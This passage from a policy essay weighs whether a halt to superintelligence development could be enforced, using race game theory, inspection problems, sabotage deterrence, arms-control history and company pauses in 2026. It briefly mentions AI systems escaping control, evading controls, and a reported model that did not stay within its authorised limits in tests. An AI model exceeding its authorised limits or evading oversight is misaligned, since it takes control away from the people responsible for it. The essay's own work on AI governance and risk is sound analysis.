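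RAND's players doubted that the government had a tested authority to shut systems down. Such an authority would serve both groups most directly, because the same order could stop either a training run or a system that has already escaped. It could also make *m* negative in the break-even condition. If it lowered the probability of a catastrophe by 10% and the harm by 5%, the expected loss would fall to 0.9 × 0.95, or 85.5% of its original value.

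Moral hazard could still cancel these gains. A company might train a riskier system because it trusts the shutdown procedure, just as people build on a floodplain because they trust the levee. Insurers deal with this by making customers pay part of each loss, and governments could do the same by making developers liable for the cost of an emergency shutdown. Governments could also have outsiders run unannounced drills and publish the failures, which would give companies whose procedures failed less reason to feel protected.

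## Whether the development of superintelligence can be stopped

A government can order a company on its own soil to shut down a dangerous system, but not a company in a rival country. Vinge argued in 1993 that if the singularity can happen, competition will make it happen, even if every government is "in deadly fear of it". He thought each advance in automation brings such a large economic or military advantage that forbidding such advances "merely assures that someone else will get them first".

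Opponents of superintelligence don't need to stop its development forever. MIRI's draft treaty sets conditions for ending the halt it proposes, and a delay of a few years might be worth having. The claim that superintelligence will be developed eventually is impossible to refute, because any halt might one day end, so it is more useful to ask how long people could hold development back and what would make them give up. Vinge thought people could still influence how the Singularity started, but he compared this to setting off an avalanche and wasn't sure which way to push.

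### The race as a two-player game

Suppose the United States and China are equally close to superintelligence, and each can either race or pause. Many people think this is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, but both would be better off if both paused than if both raced. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) describes this view and disputes it.

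Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, two of whom work for the Future of Life Institute, built a model in which the type of game depends on how bad each country thinks a loss of control would be. If a country that raced wins, there is a 15% chance that its system escapes control and ruins everyone. If a country that paused wins, it has taken every precaution and nothing goes wrong. Racing against a rival that pauses raises a country's chance of winning from 50% to about 82%. If a safe win is worth 100 and losing to the rival is worth 0, their formulas give one country these average payoffs:

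| What the country and its rival do | Catastrophe worth −100 | Catastrophe worth −400 | Catastrophe worth −1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| It races, the rival pauses | 57.2 | 20.4 | −53.1 |
| It pauses, the rival races | 6.0 | −30.8 | −104.4 |
| Both race | 27.5 | −17.5 | −107.5 |

If a catastrophe has a payoff of −100, a country does better by racing whether its rival pauses (57.2 against 50) or races (27.5 against 6). Both countries therefore race and get 27.5, though each would get 50 if both paused. Once the payoff falls below about −159 (at −400, for example), a country should do whatever its rival does. This is a trust dilemma, in which neither side wants to cheat but each fears that the other will. Below about −886 (at −1,000, for example), a country should pause whatever its rival does.

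The race becomes a coordination problem when leaders believe that losing control would be clearly worse than losing to the rival. Anyone who takes extinction seriously would value losing control at far below −159. A leader who expects an expensive accident at worst, or who thinks defeat is almost as bad as death, would not.

Whether to pause also depends on how likely the rival is to pause. At −400, pausing is the better choice if that chance is at least 31%. At −200, it has to be at least 79%. The more both sides fear a catastrophe, the less perfect their inspections need to be. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) also argues this, using the example of an American government that sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence and a 20% chance that China will build one if America doesn't. If the government thinks the two outcomes are equally disastrous, it will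 build. But if inspections cut the 20% to 5%, holding back would be safer.

Fear of a catastrophe doesn't always deter a country from racing to build superintelligence. In the model of *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the winner takes nearly everything and the country that comes second has no chance of controlling the outcome, so the size of the catastrophe has no effect on the decision to race. The table shows a weaker version of the same problem. If the rival is going to race anyway, pausing reduces the chance of catastrophe only from 15% to about 12%, a small benefit compared with the loss of most of the chance of winning.

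A country that is behind is also harder to persuade to join a pause. In Roussel's model, the further behind it is, the worse a catastrophe has to be before it would join, up to about −418. People seem to behave similarly. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were lagging were more inclined to choose unsafe development.

A pause is easier if winning the race brings a smaller advantage. In the essay collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that even very advanced AI would not let a country safely attack a nuclear-armed rival. If this raises the value of losing the race from 0 to 30, a mutual pause becomes stable at −81. In the same collection, Karl Mueller in effect replies that what leaders believe about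 AI matters as much as what it can do.

Roussel and colleagues think that leaders' fear of losing control is growing, citing the safety institutes that governments founded in 2023 and 2024. The 272 experts who took part in MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* judged that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk had at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years. But the game-theoretic model depends on leaders' beliefs rather than experts'. The "pause" in the model also has a winner, who builds a superintelligence safely, so the model supports a shared slowdown better than a ban under which nobody builds one.

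### What inspectors would have to check

A ban would have to cover advanced chips, the data centres that hold them, the weights of trained models, and research, listed here roughly from easiest to hardest to control.

Chips are the easiest to control because few companies can make the best ones. The most powerful clusters are mainly in the United States and China, according to Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors*, so an agreement between those two countries would cover most of them today. Governments could track chip sales, require chips to report their location, and confirm that owners had destroyed old ones.

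Satellite images can reveal a large data centre, but they can't show whether it is answering customers' questions or training a forbidden model. Checking that requires inspections, which countries dislike because inspectors might learn military or commercial secrets. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) suggest using an AI inspector that would read the code on site and report only whether the facility was complying, though they acknowledge that this is speculative. The countries involved would also have to trust the inspector, and an AI good enough for the job might be one of the systems they were worried about.

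According to a theory by the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, arms control works best when the military version of a technology looks different from the civilian one and the technology isn't spread through the whole economy. Katzke and Futerman use this theory to argue that a superintelligence treaty could work, because a project to build superintelligence would need the largest data centres and would stand out. Vaynman and Volpe are less hopeful. In their essay for Kreps and colleagues, they place AI in a "dead zone", where military and civilian uses look so alike that inspectors would need access to almost everything. They would rather have a cartel of leading countries and companies enforce standards that make military systems recognisable, for example by requiring separate hardware. For now their view seems closer to the truth, since the companies most likely to build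 a superintelligence also run popular chatbots, often on the same kinds of chips.

Model weights are files that are easy to copy, so an inspector who finds one copy can't prove that there isn't another. Research is even harder to track, because people carry it in their heads. A treaty could protect whistleblowers and monitor what leading scientists publish. These measures would probably reveal a large secret programme but might miss a small one. Kembery (2024), in *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation*, expects small, decentralised models to become more common and easier to train undetected. Most of the proposed controls are designed for huge data centres.

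No existing body could do all this. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear plants, has no mandate to monitor AI models, as the Arms Control Association's *Unleashing AI for Peace* points out. Even good inspections might fail late in the race. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* finds that verification slows the race while countries are still doing research but destabilizes the last stage, when one country could break out and finish first.

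### Falling costs

A ban also gets harder to enforce as the technology gets cheaper. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma 2026), a RAND study published in August, models governments trying to keep dangerous AI from people they don't trust. In the model, each potential user compares the value of a capability with the cost of getting it. After a leading company demonstrates the capability, that cost falls as hardware and algorithms improve and knowledge spreads. More people then find the capability worth getting, so controls can weaken even if nobody changes the policy.

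Training OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020 cost at least an estimated $4.6 million, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth as much. If a dangerous capability cost $1 billion to reproduce and that cost fell by two-thirds each year, it would cost about $4 million after five years. Export controls that tripled the price would delay this decline by one year, and controls that multiplied it by ten would delay it by just over two.

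A ban is harder to maintain when it has to restrain more people, because only one of them has to break it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 count of 72 research programmes in 37 countries working towards AGI, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Most of them probably had far too little money to succeed. But if each actor independently has a 5% chance of breaking a ban in a given year, the chance that at least one does is about 10% with two actors and 64% with twenty.

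Sytsma doesn't think failure is inevitable. Governments can choose enforcement methods whose costs grow slowly as the number of actors rises, such as building a check into every chip instead of sending an inspector to every building. He wants them to use the extra time to control the other things an attacker needs, which may remain scarce after the models are widespread. A terrorist with an excellent AI adviser still has to obtain the materials for a biological weapon. This is sensible advice about misuse, but it offers much less protection against a superintelligence that acts for itself and can look for ways around these controls.

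His model also starts with a capability that someone has already demonstrated. An effective ban would prevent that demonstration, so would-be builders would have no proven example to copy, though computing would keep getting cheaper.

### Threatening sabotage

Hendrycks (an AI safety researcher), Schmidt (a former chief executive of Google) and Wang (the founder of an AI company) think a voluntary moratorium would be ineffective, because armed forces want many of the capabilities that would trigger it, such as hacking, and each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret. They propose that countries rely on the threat of sabotage instead. If one country tries to build superintelligence, its rivals have good reason to sabotage the project, because they are in danger whether that country keeps or loses control of the system. They call this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the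 nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

Rivals would start with spying, then move to covert sabotage, such as spoiling a training run or making chips fail more often. If that didn't work, they could openly launch cyberattacks on a data centre's power or cooling, then bomb it, and finally threaten other targets. Defence would be difficult, because burying a large data centre would add several years and raise the total cost to hundreds of billions of dollars. Hendrycks and his co-authors believe this standoff already exists and needs no treaty, as long as the rivals all understand that it exists.

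The threat would make racing less attractive. In the first column of the table, a country gains only 7.2 by racing against a rival that pauses. If a sabotaged project is worth 0, a 13% chance of sabotage is enough to cancel the gain.

Like inspections, sabotage could fail because rivals do not notice the project in time. If the last steps towards superintelligence are software improvements, running in a data centre that looks like any other, rivals might not know what to attack. Training runs often go wrong by themselves, which gives a covert saboteur cover but also means that a government might blame an ordinary bug on an enemy and retaliate. Using sabotage to prevent a race therefore risks war between great powers, which is one of the main dangers that Katzke and Futerman see in a race.

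Hendrycks and his co-authors don't expect the standoff to last for decades. They hope the fear of sabotage will persuade countries to accept inspections, since a government that can prove its data centres are harmless is less likely to have them sabotaged. This threat could help enforce a treaty like MIRI's, which also allows attacks as a last resort.

### Nuclear weapons, germs and clones

In 1963 President Kennedy feared that fifteen to twenty-five countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Today nine do. Most countries joined the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, and several gave up weapons or plans to build them, partly because the United States promised to defend its allies and partly because cheating is hard. A bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which is made in large plants that inspectors can check. North Korea still left the treaty and tested a bomb.

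Advanced chips are the closest thing AI has to enriched uranium, but the computing power needed for a given level of AI keeps falling, while physics sets a minimum amount of material for a bomb. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty let the five countries that had already tested bombs keep them, whereas a ban on superintelligence would have to restrain those leading AI development.

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention bound the leading powers but provided no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly built up a programme that employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than sixty people, and Soviet officials blamed bad meat. Countries later tried to add inspections, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, partly to protect commercial and defence secrets. If the Soviet Union could hide a programme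 of that size, an AI treaty without inspections would deserve little trust.

Human cloning has been the easiest of the three to prevent. Dozens of countries outlawed it after scientists announced the birth of Dolly the cloned sheep in 1997, and nobody has produced a confirmed human clone, even though no binding worldwide treaty forbids it. The method is unreliable (Dolly was the only lamb from 277 attempts), and a country that cloned people would gain no wealth or military power. Taboos alone are weaker than the record on cloning suggests. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of babies whose genes he had edited when they were embryos, despite a similar taboo, and he went to prison for the editing.

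Restraint has therefore lasted best where cheating was pointless or easy to detect. Neither condition seems to hold for superintelligence, because the gains could be enormous and the work resembles ordinary business. The 1972 US-Soviet agreement to limit missile defences is a more encouraging precedent. Each side feared the race more than it wanted the defences, satellites could detect radars and launchers, and the agreement lasted thirty years, until the United States withdrew. So rivals can restrain themselves for decades, but they probably need the beliefs in the second column of the table and a reliable way to check each other's compliance.

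### Pauses and promises in 2026

AI companies paused work several times in 2026. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August, according to its own account, *Path to Astra*. Anthropic said on 31 August that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In late September OpenAI announced a broader pause of all other training of its most capable models, and said it would resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards. The Wall Street Journal then reported that OpenAI was shelving the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

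These decisions delayed the companies and probably cost them money, so competition does not rule out every pause. But a company that pauses to repair its own safeguards also protects its business, and it decides for itself when to start again. A lasting halt would require it to stop for years when nothing had obviously gone wrong, while trusting its rivals to do the same. The short pauses also had little visible effect on the overall pace. METR's estimate that the pace at Anthropic had doubled is for October, after the company's pause.

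Until February, Anthropic's safety policy included a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that under the new version, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The change follows the logic of the prisoner's dilemma, since a pledge to pause made by only one company benefits its competitors.

In September Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier", which proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress, and international cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first, which a company can do alone, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match it. Coordination requires other companies to take part. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three competing laboratories and finds that when one slows down, its rivals slow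 only part of the way, so the industry gets only part of the safety benefit of a common rule.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six companies signed on 29 September, commits the companies to internal controls and audits, but it is voluntary, sets no penalties and doesn't limit how fast they develop AI. A few days before the signing, Trump said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". Gan argues that the accord might reduce risk through better safety work but won't slow the race, because each laboratory gains as much as before from going faster.

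He was more willing to talk to China. On 25 September, after his summit with Xi Jinping, the American government announced a channel for discussing AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November. RAND's players had wanted a private line to Beijing, so the channel could help in an emergency. The two countries didn't agree to limit development, but trust dilemmas are easier to solve when the parties can talk.

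None of this tests Vinge's prediction that governments couldn't stop the development of superintelligence even if they were terrified of it, because in 2026 the most important government wasn't terrified and didn't try to stop it.

*Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026), a RAND study, surveyed 24 experts based in the United States about 11 kinds of legal and policy measures in January and February 2025. It used the Delphi method, in which participants answer several rounds of questions and can revise their views after seeing the group's answers. The experts thought most of the measures were of uncertain value and feasibility, and by the end they had become more doubtful that most were feasible. They were most hopeful about voluntary safety standards and rewards for people who find and disclose risks, and least hopeful about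 mandatory audits, mandatory standards and government restrictions on particular actors. They also thought the federal government was unlikely to adopt comprehensive measures within five to ten years.

The voluntary accord fits that forecast well. But the panel was small and answered before the incidents of 2026, and judgements about what is politically likely can change quickly after a disaster. They can also be self-fulfilling, because politicians are less likely to try if every expert tells them there is no point.

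### What a delay would buy

People who doubt that a ban would last might still want to delay superintelligence by a year or two. Gan gives the most detailed account of what a delay could achieve. He considers the period between AI that can automate programming for machine learning and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Three racing laboratories take 18 months to get from the first to the second, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule chosen to serve their joint interests, they take 69 months and the chance falls to about 4%. If they keep racing but use a quarter of their computing power for safety research instead of a twentieth, the chance is still about 54%.

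Gan uses these figures to illustrate an argument, not to forecast. He took the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. He also set the value of safety research so that a 12-month pause would reduce the risk to 40%, so the large benefit of delay is partly an assumption. If researchers learned nothing in the extra time, a slower transition could even be more dangerous, because people would live with risky systems for longer.

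His formulas also suggest that delay is harder than it sounds. Halving the share of computing power that goes to research on capabilities, from 50% to 25%, postpones the end of the period by only four months, because companies keep adding chips. Companies would have to cut the share to about 8% to postpone it by a year, and to about 1.6% to postpone it by two years. A limit on new chips would make a long delay much easier.

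A short delay would allow fewer deaths than a long one, so it has to achieve less to be worthwhile. Even if superintelligence would prevent every death, a one-year delay would be worthwhile if it cut the risk of extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points, a tenth of what a ten-year delay would need. Someone who puts the risk at 10% could reasonably expect a well-used year to achieve that. But a delay would benefit some people and harm others. A child has decades of life to protect and can easily wait, while someone with a fatal disease might lose their only chance of a cure. Governments would gain time to build the shutdown systems and inspections they lack, but they might waste it, as Britain wasted much of the time it had to prepare for a pandemic after Exercise Cygnus.

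Countries and companies in second place would also gain if the leader paused alone. If the leader is six months ahead and pauses for a year, its rival may reach superintelligence first, only about six months later than the leader would have, and a less careful developer might then control it. A leader can safely use some of its lead for extra caution, but a delay longer than its lead needs the rival's agreement.

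Sarah Kreps, in her essay for Kreps and colleagues, sees a danger in waiting even if everyone agrees to it, because countries are most likely to misjudge one another in the uncertain period before AGI arrives. She thinks a faster and more open race could be safer. Miles Brundage replies that speed makes companies and countries cut corners. A delay with inspections could address both worries, since it would give people more time to be careful and less reason to guess what their rivals were doing.
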